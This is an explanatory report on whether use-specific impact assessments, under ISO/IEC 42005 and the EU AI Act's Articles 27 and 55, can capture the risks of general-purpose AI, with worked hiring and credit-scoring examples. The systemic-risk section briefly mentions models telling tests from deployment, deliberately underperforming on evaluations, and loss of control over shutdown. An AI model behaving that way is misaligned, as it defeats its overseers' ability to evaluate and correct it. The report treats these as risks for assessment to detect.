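# Can use-specific impact assessments identify the risks of general-purpose and frontier AI?

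## What an impact assessment needs to know, and what general-purpose AI leaves open

An impact assessment is a study that an organisation writes before starting a project, to work out whom the project will affect, how, and how badly. The best-known kind deals with the environment. For example, a company that wants to build a dam first has to describe the river and the people downstream. Organisations also assess effects on privacy, security and human rights, and more recently they have begun to assess artificial intelligence. AI assessments are usually use-specific, meaning that they cover the likely effects of one system, for a stated purpose, in a stated setting, on groups of people whom the assessor can identify.

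An assessor can easily identify the purpose, setting and affected groups for software that ranks job applications. This is much harder for the model behind a chat assistant, because people use it for tasks as different as planning a holiday and drafting a lawsuit, and the assessment may be due before those people have signed up. Researchers, standards bodies and regulators disagree about whether use-specific assessments can still identify the important risks of such models. The answer matters legally because, for example, Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain users of high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

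### The steps of the method

ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025) gives the most general current account of the method. It is a voluntary international standard, numbered 42005 and published in May 2025. In the final draft, from January 2025, ISO/IEC define the assessment as a formal, documented process in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers the impacts on individuals, groups and societies.

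The assessor first records what the system can do, its purpose, its intended and unintended uses, and where it will run, including the geographical area and languages. The assessor then identifies the people involved, whom the standard divides into those the system affects directly and other interested parties. Next, the assessor lists benefits and harms, with separate entries for system failures and misuse. To judge how severe a harm is, the organisation needs scales and thresholds set beforehand. It also needs some idea of how probable the harm is. The EU AI Act, whose definitions the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 3*, treats risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The organisation then chooses measures against the harms, someone approves the document, and monitoring begins.

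ISO/IEC recommend a new review when the system's intended use, users, data, performance or operating environment changes, or when the law does, and they recommend completing it before the organisation puts the change into effect. This works well when the organisation makes the change, but less well when a user finds a new purpose for the system and tells nobody.

The drafters took their definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse from a 2014 safety guide, replacing "a product or system" with "an AI system". Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the developer or provider did not intend it but it can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A note adds that this includes children, elderly people and people with disabilities. The definition covers someone who stands on the top rung of a ladder, or a recruiter who uses a tool to rank job applications and stops reading after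 the first twenty names. It is less clear that it covers a fraudster who wants a chat assistant to write a thousand personalised letters. He is an intended user only if every adult with an internet connection is one, and in that case the word "intended" no longer narrows the definition.

The standard similarly narrows one of its headings. The final draft contains both "Actual and potential impacts" and "Actual and reasonably foreseeable impacts", and the published edition has the second. Potential impacts include anything that could happen, while reasonably foreseeable impacts are limited to what a sensible assessor could have thought of in advance. That depends heavily on how much the assessor knows about the use.

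The standard can be used to assess more than finished products. An organisation can set the scope as a component of a system and describe its own role as that of a model provider. The form also has a place for capabilities. A company with a general-purpose model could therefore try to fill it in.

### General-purpose models and who answers for them

The most widely quoted definition of a general-purpose AI model comes from the EU AI Act. According to *General-purpose AI models*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, such a model shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however its maker markets it, and can become part of many different products. Researchers often use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5 General purpose AI*, from the New Zealand government agency Callaghan Innovation, explains that a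 general-purpose AI system is such a model plus other components, such as a user interface. Some researchers distinguish models from systems differently. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) defines a "system" as a model in an application context, which makes a plain chat assistant hard to classify because it has an interface but no particular application.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, defines frontier AI as general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced of its day, so a frontier model is one at or near that level. It defines an AI agent as AI that pursues goals with little or no human oversight by using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or doing things on the web. The EU AI Act does not define an agent, and the European Commission considers the existing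 definitions of systems and models sufficient.

Under the Act's definitions, as the Bundesnetzagentur lists them, a provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but personal, non-professional use does not count. A teenager who asks a chat assistant for diet advice at home is therefore not a deployer, and the only organisation in a position to assess that use is the provider, which does not know about it.

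Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm. For a model, the term also covers a capability that could become a source of harm. A risk scenario is the sequence of steps from the hazard to the harm. For example, a model's ability to imitate a particular person's writing is a hazard. In one risk scenario, a fraudster uses the model to copy that person's style in an email to the accounts department and persuades a clerk to send money.

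### The same form for two products

Suppose a supermarket chain wants software to rank applications for jobs in its shops, and a technology company is about to release a general chat model. Both fill in the same five fields.

| Field | Tool that ranks job applications | General chat model before release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Put applications in order, so that a recruiter reads the strongest first | Answer questions and help with tasks |
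| Setting | Personnel office of one chain in one country; a recruiter decides | The company's own app, plus any product that other firms build on the model |
| Affected people | 20,000 applicants a year, half of them women; the recruiters | Users of unknown age and circumstances; anyone they write about, decide about or deceive |
| Harms | A qualified applicant ranks too low because of sex, age or disability and gets no interview | Any entry in a catalogue of AI harms |
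| Likelihood | An estimate from a trial on last year's applications | No estimate |

The supermarket can even estimate how many people the tool would harm. Suppose recruiters read only the top 2,000 applications, and in the trial these include 11% of the men and 9% of the women, although the two groups are equally qualified. That is 1,100 men and 900 women, where equal treatment would give 1,000 of each, so about 100 women a year would lose their chance of an interview. These figures are invented, but a real chain could use its own and then decide whether to fix the tool or drop it. Lawmakers can also write rules for a specific use. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 can require a bias audit for automated tools that help to decide on hiring and promotion because their purpose is known.

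An impact assessment of a general-purpose model can state a purpose, but that purpose doesn't rule out any uses. In *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) draw a comparison with the car industry, where engineers systematically describe the conditions an automated vehicle must handle. They think an equivalent description is practically impossible for a foundation model. They see the same problem with ordinary risk analysis, which needs a context of use.

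The company knows only part of the setting, its own app, and it knows the affected people only in aggregate. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a company can't tell from such a figure which users are fourteen, ill, or about to rely on an answer. The figure also leaves out affected people who never use the product.

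The harms field has the opposite problem of too many possible entries. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, found catalogues of AI risk that ranged from a top ten to thousands of entries. The catalogues came with little guidance on which entries apply to which use, so the company could copy out a whole one without learning which risks apply to its own use.

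Likelihood is the field the company cannot complete. It can measure how often the model gets a summary wrong, but a false sentence does little harm in the summary of a film review and can do a lot in the summary of a contract, to use an example from Piorkowski and colleagues. Without knowing how many people summarise contracts, the company cannot turn an error rate into a probability of harm. Sometimes it can't even count the errors. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, points out that defining the task for a narrow AI settles what counts as a right answer, whereas nobody has settled this for general-purpose AI. The paper cites tests by Rein (2025) on programming tasks, which were chosen because a machine could check the results. Even there, code that passed the checks was often unfit for use.

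The ranking tool also appears on the right-hand side, when a recruiter at a small firm pastes forty applications into the chat assistant and asks for the best five. The use, the kind of people affected and the possible harm are the same as at the supermarket, but none of them appear on the chat company's form.

### Two views of the empty fields

One view is that the empty fields are accurate, because a model that nobody is using has no impact to assess yet. Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research defend this view most firmly. Developers used to train one model per problem, such as deciding whether a bank should approve a loan or whether an image shows a cancerous cell, so governing the model meant governing its use. This is no longer true of foundation models, and in their view the use determines which risks matter. Hallucination, a model's tendency to present false information as fact,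 is serious in a summary of search results but perhaps irrelevant in a brainstorming session for a novel.

Mock and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from software engineering. A team that lets a model write some of its code has no reason to drop its tests, because the tests depend on what the program is for, regardless of who or what wrote it. Similarly, a system that recognises pedestrians for an automated car has to be more reliable than one that recommends products in an online shop, even if both run on the same model.

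Another argument for assessing specific uses concerns accountability. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), testing a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because they arise from the combination of model and application. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) adds the political argument that if regulators evaluate impacts, companies further up the supply chain have a reason to prevent them, and countries that cannot afford to test frontier models can still hold someone responsible.

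There is good evidence against relying on tests of the model alone. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, though their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results gave unsafe or ambiguous clinical answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

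But the second study found its failures by observing real use rather than by predicting them on a form. *Open Veins* concedes that impact data do not currently exist, since developers have no incentive to collect them and deployers often lack the means. And the IBM framework suits an organisation that already has a use in mind and is looking for a model. The provider of a chat model starts with the model and has no particular use in mind. IBM's own *AI Risk Atlas* (2025) lists this "incomplete usage definition", which is normal for a general chat model, as a risk in itself, because it is difficult to determine a model's relevant risks without knowing how, where and for what people will use it.

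On the other view, some hazards come from what a model can do and how widely it spreads, so an assessment based on declared uses will miss them. Biological weapons are the clearest example, because no customer would declare that use. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons.

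The argument from scale is less dramatic but probably more important for ordinary life. Suppose a ranking tool wrongly passes over one qualified applicant in twenty. If a woman applies to ten supermarket chains that use unrelated tools, the chance that all ten pass her over is 0.05 to the tenth power, or about one in ten trillion. If all ten tools are built on the same model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in twenty. Ten careful impact assessments, each correct about its own tool, would find the same error rate in both cases. Real cases fall between these two extremes, but Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it, and that even separately developed models may share weaknesses.

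*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) argues that greater capability and wider deployment make severe impacts more likely, so an assessor's scale should extend to "catastrophic". The EU AI Act has a separate procedure for the most capable models, which it calls models with systemic risk.

This view also has weaknesses. Capability tests can be unreliable. Models increasingly distinguish a test from real deployment, and the UK's AI Safety Institute stated in 2024 that evaluations could not yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. Capabilities also change after testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that new tools or instructions can change what a deployed system is able to do, and that an extra capability might help to detect errors in one deployment and support harmful use in another. It concludes that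 evaluation has to follow the actual deployment, which supports the first view.

An assessor cannot estimate how much harm to expect from a hazard alone. The assessor also needs a risk scenario, which includes someone with a purpose, a setting and a victim. The form for a use-specific impact assessment has fields for these same details. People who assess capabilities therefore also depend on uses, but they have to imagine them, usually starting with the worst.

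### Four questions for any case

Cases can partly settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether the harms from general-purpose AI mostly come from uses that someone could have described beforehand. If so, assessors need to be more diligent and may need better forms; otherwise, impact assessments need something else alongside them. Four questions distinguish these possibilities.

1. Was the use known when the assessment fell due? An unintended use counts as known if an assessor could readily have predicted it.

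2. Were the affected people known? This can fail even when the use is clear. A company that sells an assistant for writing emails knows what it is for, and has no idea who will receive the emails.

3. Could the assessor express the harm as harm to a person or a right? An applicant who loses an interview because of her sex has an obvious complaint. It is harder to say who has one if many small losses of independent judgement add up to weaker institutions, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues discuss and call highly speculative.

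4. Did the harm arise from one use, or from many together? The applicant whom ten supermarkets turn away has suffered something that no single supermarket did to her. More forms of the same kind would not reveal it, however well each chain filled in its own. Somebody would have to compare the ten tools and notice that they share a model.

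## The EU AI Act's fundamental rights assessment of a single use

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes use-specific assessment a legal duty for high-risk systems. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers the rights in the EU's Charter, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its "intended purpose", so the meaning of that phrase determines which uses anyone has to assess. The phrase has caused trouble since the first draft of the law.

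### How risk came to depend on intended purpose

The phrase comes from product safety law. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain it using the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground for drainage or reinforcement. Manufacturers have to meet one European standard to sell a geotextile for roads and another to sell it for dams, even if the fabric is the same. Purpose matters in consumer law too. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony that was two centimetres taller than advertised, because the buyer wanted it for competitions and it was too tall to enter them.

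The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 applied this logic to software. It defined an AI system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Annex III listed sensitive uses, such as scoring borrowers, marking exams and examining asylum applications. Boine and Rolnick's table has 21 of them. A provider who intended a system for one of these uses had to control its training data, test it, and make it accurate enough for that use. The tests only had to cover what the purpose required. This is sensible for a program that sorts job applications, since the provider can check whether it treats men and women alike and has no reason to test it on medical questions.

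The Commission's proposal was already out of date for language models when it was published. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, in June 2020, without any single use in mind. Researchers later got a large language model to reproduce the scores of COMPAS, a program that American judges and probation officers use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Predicting reoffending was on the Commission's list of high-risk uses, so COMPAS would have been high-risk in Europe, but the language model would not have been because nobody had offered it for that purpose.

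### Boine and Rolnick's objection

Claire Boine, a legal scholar, and David Rolnick, a computer scientist, think the mismatch has a historical cause. In 2018 the Commission still described AI as systems that analyse their environment and act with some autonomy. Public debate then turned to statistical programs, especially COMPAS, which ProPublica had found to be biased against Black defendants. COMPAS was mostly a regression on a handful of variables. By 2021 the Commission defined AI as software that works towards human-defined objectives. Boine and Rolnick argue that its proposal adopted three beliefs from the debate about statistical programs, and that these beliefs are false for general-purpose systems.

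The proposal for the AI Act assumed that a system can do harm only in a high-stakes setting. Two counterexamples are ChatGPT's false claim that an American radio host had embezzled money, and the companion chatbot Replika's encouragement of a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The proposal also assumed that the victims of AI are individuals, whereas a general-purpose system could polarise a society or concentrate power in the few companies that everyone depends on. Its third assumption was that harm comes from bad data, but a drug-discovery model with sound data generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons after researchers reversed its toxicity setting.

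The radio host and the plot against the Queen are strong evidence against relying on a list of uses, because both were real events outside any listed use. The harms to society are weaker evidence because they were mostly predictions. The drug-discovery model shows that good data do not make a model safe, but it was a specialised tool, so it shows little about general-purpose models in particular.

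Their legal argument is better and doesn't depend on the examples. A provider of a high-risk system had to identify foreseeable risks and reduce them through design, choose data that suited the people on whom customers would use the system, and reach a level of accuracy appropriate to the purpose. Each of these duties assumes that the system's purpose is set before the system is built. A geotextile maker can adapt the fabric to roads or dams, but the provider of a general-purpose system cannot choose separate data and methods for every use, partly because there are too many uses and partly because the result would no longer be general-purpose.

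Customers could not easily comply on the provider's behalf either. According to Boine and Rolnick, a customer would need access to the training data to check whether the data represented the local population, and enough technical information to write the documentation. It would usually also have to train the model further. Many of these customers are schools, courts and emergency services, which rarely have the staff for this. Boine and Rolnick expected such organisations to ignore the law, avoid general-purpose systems for sensitive work or, least likely, comply fully.

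Lawmakers tried several ways to fix this. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states, proposed treating general-purpose systems as having no intended purpose, so that selling one would trigger no duties. In May 2022 it reversed this and gave most of the high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways, unless the provider explicitly excluded such uses. By November 2022 it had postponed the question to a later legal act. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the Council adopted that text.

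The final Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, including Article 55 for the most capable ones. It also has Article 27, which was not in the 2021 proposal. The high-risk category still depends on intended purpose.

### What a deployer has to write

Article 27 partly addresses Boine and Rolnick's objection about timing, because it requires the deployer to do the assessment. A hospital about to use a system knows what it will use it for, even if the company that trained the underlying model never considered hospitals.

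The duty covers only some of the organisations that use high-risk AI. *Article 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services when they use systems for the purposes in Annex III, except critical infrastructure such as the water supply. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A supermarket chain that uses AI to rank job applications is therefore exempt, although its ranking tool is high-risk. A small firm whose recruiter pastes applications into a chat assistant is also exempt.

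A deployer within the scope has to describe six things:

1. the processes in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose;
2. the period and frequency of use;
3. the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect in that specific context;
4. the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the information that the provider has to supply;
5. how it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use;
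6. what it will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint mechanisms.

A deployer can describe its own processes, timetable, customers and complaints desk without help, but it relies on the provider for information about the risks and human oversight. The Act is worded as if the provider had foreseen the deployer's use and written instructions for it.

A deployer must complete the assessment before the first use. Paragraph 2, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, lets a deployer in similar cases rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's. The deployer must update the information if, during use, it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed or is out of date. This is weaker than ISO/IEC's advice to review before a change takes effect, and a deployer may not know that its supplier has replaced the model.

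The European Commission published a draft of the official assessment form on 16 November 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its questions follow the structure of Article 27(1). The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, wrote the form with input from the EU's rights agency. An explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. Once the form is final, deployers will have to use it and send the result to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale.

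Deployers could also volunteer, by 4 December 2026, to try the draft on one of their own systems. If too many apply, the Commission will choose a balanced set of use areas, deployers and member states. The Commission does not mention balancing specialised systems against ones built on general-purpose models, though a trial with both would quickly show which questions deployers can't answer.

The trial is useful in any case, because many people who work with high-risk AI do not know how to assess its risks to rights systematically. FRA, the EU rights agency, found this in a 2025 report based on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. They have some time to learn, since Article 27 applies from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because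 the technical standards were missing. By that October, only the standard on quality management had been published.

### When a general assistant counts as high-risk

Article 27 applies to a general chat assistant only if the assistant is a high-risk system. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An assistant presented this way is therefore a high-risk system even if its provider never mentioned loans or exams.

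A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by excluding a use in one sentence of its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. It has to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials. In *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the law firm William Fry reads this as a message to providers of general-purpose systems and of "copilots", the assistants that companies build into office software.

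Even the final guidelines would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. There was no sign of one by early December.

It is too early to observe what providers will do, but the rule gives them an incentive to exclude high-risk uses on paper. Suppose a company sells an assistant "for any task at work". If it excludes nothing, the assistant is high-risk, and the company must meet the requirements for credit scoring, exam marking, recruitment and every other listed use at once, which Boine and Rolnick considered impossible. If the company instead excludes those uses consistently in its terms, manual and website, the assistant is not high-risk on this ground. A lawyer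 and a web editor could make these edits in perhaps a few weeks, without any change to the model.

Boine and Rolnick made the same criticism of the Council's text of May 2022. They expected providers simply to exclude the listed uses, because the list was short and specific. Paragraph 12 improves on that text. It would cover a company whose terms forbid use in recruitment while its website shows the assistant ranking applicants, as some probably do. But it concerns how providers describe their products, and does not require them to block an excluded use or find out how many customers ignore the exclusion.

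Suppose that a provider does accept high-risk status for its assistant. More organisations would then have to write assessments, many of them pointless. A town hall that uses the assistant to summarise minutes would be a public body deploying a high-risk system, so it would have to assess how that use affects fundamental rights. Read literally, Article 27 would also require an assessment from a florist who uses the assistant to describe bouquets, because it covers every deployer of a system intended for credit scoring, and the assistant would now be such a system. A court seems very unlikely to accept this reading. Each assessment would still describe only one organisation's use, and none would cover people who consult the assistant at home, since they are not deployers.

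So the draft rule will probably lead mainly to better-written exclusions. If a customer disregards one and changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, the customer takes on the provider's duties under Article 25 of the Act, which the European Commission summarises in paragraph 14. Normally the original provider must help the new one with information and technical access. Article 25(2), as adopted in 2024, removes this obligation if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A careful exclusion therefore keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and also lets its maker withhold the documentation.

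### Rating each right separately

Article 27 lists what a deployer has to describe but contains no scale for judging how serious a risk is. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has developed one of the more detailed methods for doing this. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) discusses the elements of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a newer version, written as a guide for researchers who apply for EU money. Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act, but the Commission's research department published the guide with a notice that it is not official EU guidance.

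The assessor takes one right at a time. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that likelihood depends on how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, while severity depends on how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The assessor then combines likelihood and severity into a level for that right, which is low, medium, high or very high.

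Mantelero does not turn the levels into numbers or average them across rights, because an average can hide a very high risk to one right. Suppose an assessor used numbers from 1 for low to 4 for very high, and a system scored 4 on discrimination and 1 on five other rights. The average would be 9 divided by 6, or 1.5, halfway between low and medium. A manager who saw only that figure would approve a system that discriminates severely. With separate ratings, the very high rating for discrimination remains visible, and someone has to address it.

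However, the method doesn't settle trade-offs. If one design is worse for privacy and another is worse for equal treatment, the assessor has only verbal ratings to compare and must choose between the designs by argument. That is probably right for fundamental rights, where a gain in one does not obviously make up for a loss in another. The four-level scale is also coarse, particularly for very unlikely but very severe harms.

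Mantelero gives another reason to assess each right separately. Companies already write data protection impact assessments, which in theory cover other rights too. In practice, he argues, these assessments frame every issue in data protection terms and give other rights little attention. Article 27(4), which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, at least prevents them from fully replacing the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Where a data protection assessment already meets part of the duty, the FRIA must complement it.

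Reach is the difficult part of the method for the maker of a chat assistant, because the maker does not know how many people rely on the assistant for any one use, whereas a deployer with a single use in mind can count them.

### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank receives 30,000 personal loan applications a year. It subscribes to a general-purpose assistant and writes a page of instructions telling it to read each application and three months of bank statements, then return a score from 0 to 100. A loan officer makes the decision but usually refuses applicants who score below 50. The supplier has clearly excluded credit decisions from the assistant's uses in all its materials.

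The scoring is a high-risk use because Annex III lists credit scoring. The loan officer's involvement does not change that under the draft guidelines, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) describes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. A bank that usually follows the score could hardly claim this exception.

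The bank can now try to fill in the six items.

| Article 27(1) item | What the bank can write | Facts about the model that it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The assistant scores each personal loan application; an officer decides | None, but the supplier's stated purpose excludes this process |
| Period and frequency | From January 2028, about 30,000 times a year | How long the supplier will keep the same version available |
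| People affected | Applicants, their families, and anyone whose name appears in the statements | None |
| Specific risks | Refusal of people who would have repaid, possibly more often in some groups; disclosure of illness or religion through payments | Error rates for each group; what the model infers from names and addresses; whether it scores the same file the same way twice |
| Human oversight | Officers can overrule the score and re-examine a weekly sample without seeing it | Instructions for this use; typical signs of a bad score; whether the reasons that the model gives are the real ones |
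| Measures if harm occurs | A complaints desk, a fresh decision by hand, and a way to switch the scoring off | Whether the bank can still run the old version to reproduce a disputed score |

The gaps are mainly in the rows on risks and oversight, where Article 27 expects the bank to take into account information that the provider supplies. The bank became the provider itself when it overrode the supplier's exclusion of credit scoring, so it would have to supply that information to itself. If the supplier had not excluded credit scoring, paragraph 12 would have made the supplier responsible for a high-risk system, and it would have owed the bank instructions and accuracy figures, including figures for specific groups where appropriate. The exclusion therefore removes much of the information that the bank's assessment needs.

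A bank could avoid this by buying a credit-scoring product from a specialist company that built it on the same model. The specialist would be the provider, with one intended purpose, and would be required to give the bank proper instructions. But it would have to get the facts in the right-hand column from the model's maker or find them out by testing.

Testing can fill more of that column than Boine and Rolnick suggest. The bank can check whether the scores are unfair without the training data, by running the assistant on 10,000 old loans and looking at the customers who repaid. Suppose that 8% of reliable borrowers born in the country score below 50, and 14% of those born abroad do. If 5,000 reliable borrowers born abroad apply each year, 700 will score below 50, compared with 400 at the 8% rate. About 300 more people a year would probably be refused a loan. The bank can also change only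 the name on an application and see whether the score moves, or submit the same file twenty times and see how much the score varies.

Old loans include only people whom the bank approved, so such a trial cannot show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. This well-known problem also affects specialised scoring programs, which banks use anyway.

The bank can use these results to apply Mantelero's levels. Discrimination is very probable, because the trial found it. It affects a sixth of the applicants, it can leave someone without the car they need for work, and a complaint can correct it only if the applicant suspects something. An assessor might reasonably rate this risk as high. The risk to data protection might be medium if the supplier deletes the statements quickly. The annex to Mantelero's guide also lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection, so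 the bank would need a separate rating for that. These ratings are illustrative, but the bank could defend each one with its own evidence.

The bank's trial results can become outdated when the supplier changes the model. Suppose the supplier releases a new version in March and 18% of reliable borrowers born abroad now score below 50. That is 900 people, or 500 more than at the lower rate. The bank has changed nothing, and its descriptions of the process, the applicants and the complaints desk are still correct. Only the entry on risks is wrong, and the bank has no duty to update it until it considers the entry out of date. To detect the change, the bank would have to repeat the trial after every new version, so it would need the supplier to announce each one. A sensible bank would put this in the contract or insist on a fixed version, but Article 27 does not expressly require either.

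The form also has no place for what other banks are doing. If ten banks use the same model and it misjudges the same applicant, all ten may refuse her, as in the supermarket example. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, recommended that FRIAs cover collective and societal harms. A single bank could hardly assess such harms here, because it doesn't know which models its competitors use. Every bank has to send its completed form to the market surveillance authority, which could notice that ten banks depend on one model if they all named it. However, none of the six items on the form expressly requires banks to name the model.

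## The EU AI Act's systemic risk assessment of a whole model

The company that trained the bank's model may have to write its own assessment. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", even if no one has chosen a use for the model yet. Because this assessment covers the whole model, it could in principle find a fault that ten banks share. Whether it does depends largely on how providers and regulators interpret "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

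### Which models count

Article 3(65), whose text appears in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

1. It is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
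3. It can spread at scale along the value chain, for example from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

The term "systemic risk" is older in finance, where it means a risk that could bring down the whole system, as when one bank's collapse ruins others. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of individual models, whereas finance researchers concentrate on how institutions affect one another.

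Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. Training the same model on 18 trillion tokens would take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations, which is over the threshold.

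A provider can calculate training compute without knowing how the model will be used or by whom, so it can find out that it has these duties while the model is still in training. But training compute is a crude measure of risk. Hacker and colleagues point out that a compute threshold can miss a small model that runs inside critical infrastructure and include a large one that hardly anyone uses. The threshold also goes out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but in their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years.

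### From a list of risks to a decision

Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. Finally, they must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

The article does not explain how to do this. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary. Providers can comply with the Act in other ways, and signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

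A provider that follows the Code first identifies risks. Appendix 1.1 contains five broad types, one for each area of harm in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society at large. The provider lists the risks of these types that its model could pose, drawing on incident reports and on what it knows about similar models. It keeps the ones that are systemic, using the three conditions in Article 3(65). Whatever the result, it must also assess the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4:

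- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for instance if the model makes it much easier for a novice to produce a weapon;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, such as large-scale attacks on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

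The second step is to write scenarios for each risk. For cyber offence, a scenario might be a criminal gang without a skilled programmer using the model to break into a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) required providers to write at least one scenario per risk and to consider foreseeable misuse, "whether negligent, reckless, or wilful". The final Code requires only "appropriate" scenarios and leaves their number and detail to the provider.

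The provider then gathers evidence by reading the literature and consulting incident databases, and it may interview experts or people whom the model could affect. It also tests the model, with methods ranging from question sets to studies of how much the model helps a novice. Some of this testing must be open-ended, so that it can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Testers must get the best performance they can from the model and guard against it deliberately doing badly when it detects a test. Independent outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless it is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the provider cannot find anyone qualified.

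The provider then estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. Suppose 50 gangs attack hospitals each year and 2% succeed without the model, or one a year. If the model would raise the success rate to 10%, five would succeed. The provider can roughly estimate the 10% by having testers use the model to attack a simulated hospital network. The number of gangs has to come from the police or security companies, since no test of the model can supply it, and it depends on who would want to use the model and for what. The Code does not require figures like these, and a provider may instead rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical".

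After that, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must allow a safety margin, since the tests may have missed something. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and go through the steps again. The obvious weakness is that the provider sets its own tiers, although it must justify them to the AI Office, which receives an unredacted report on the model, normally by the time of release.

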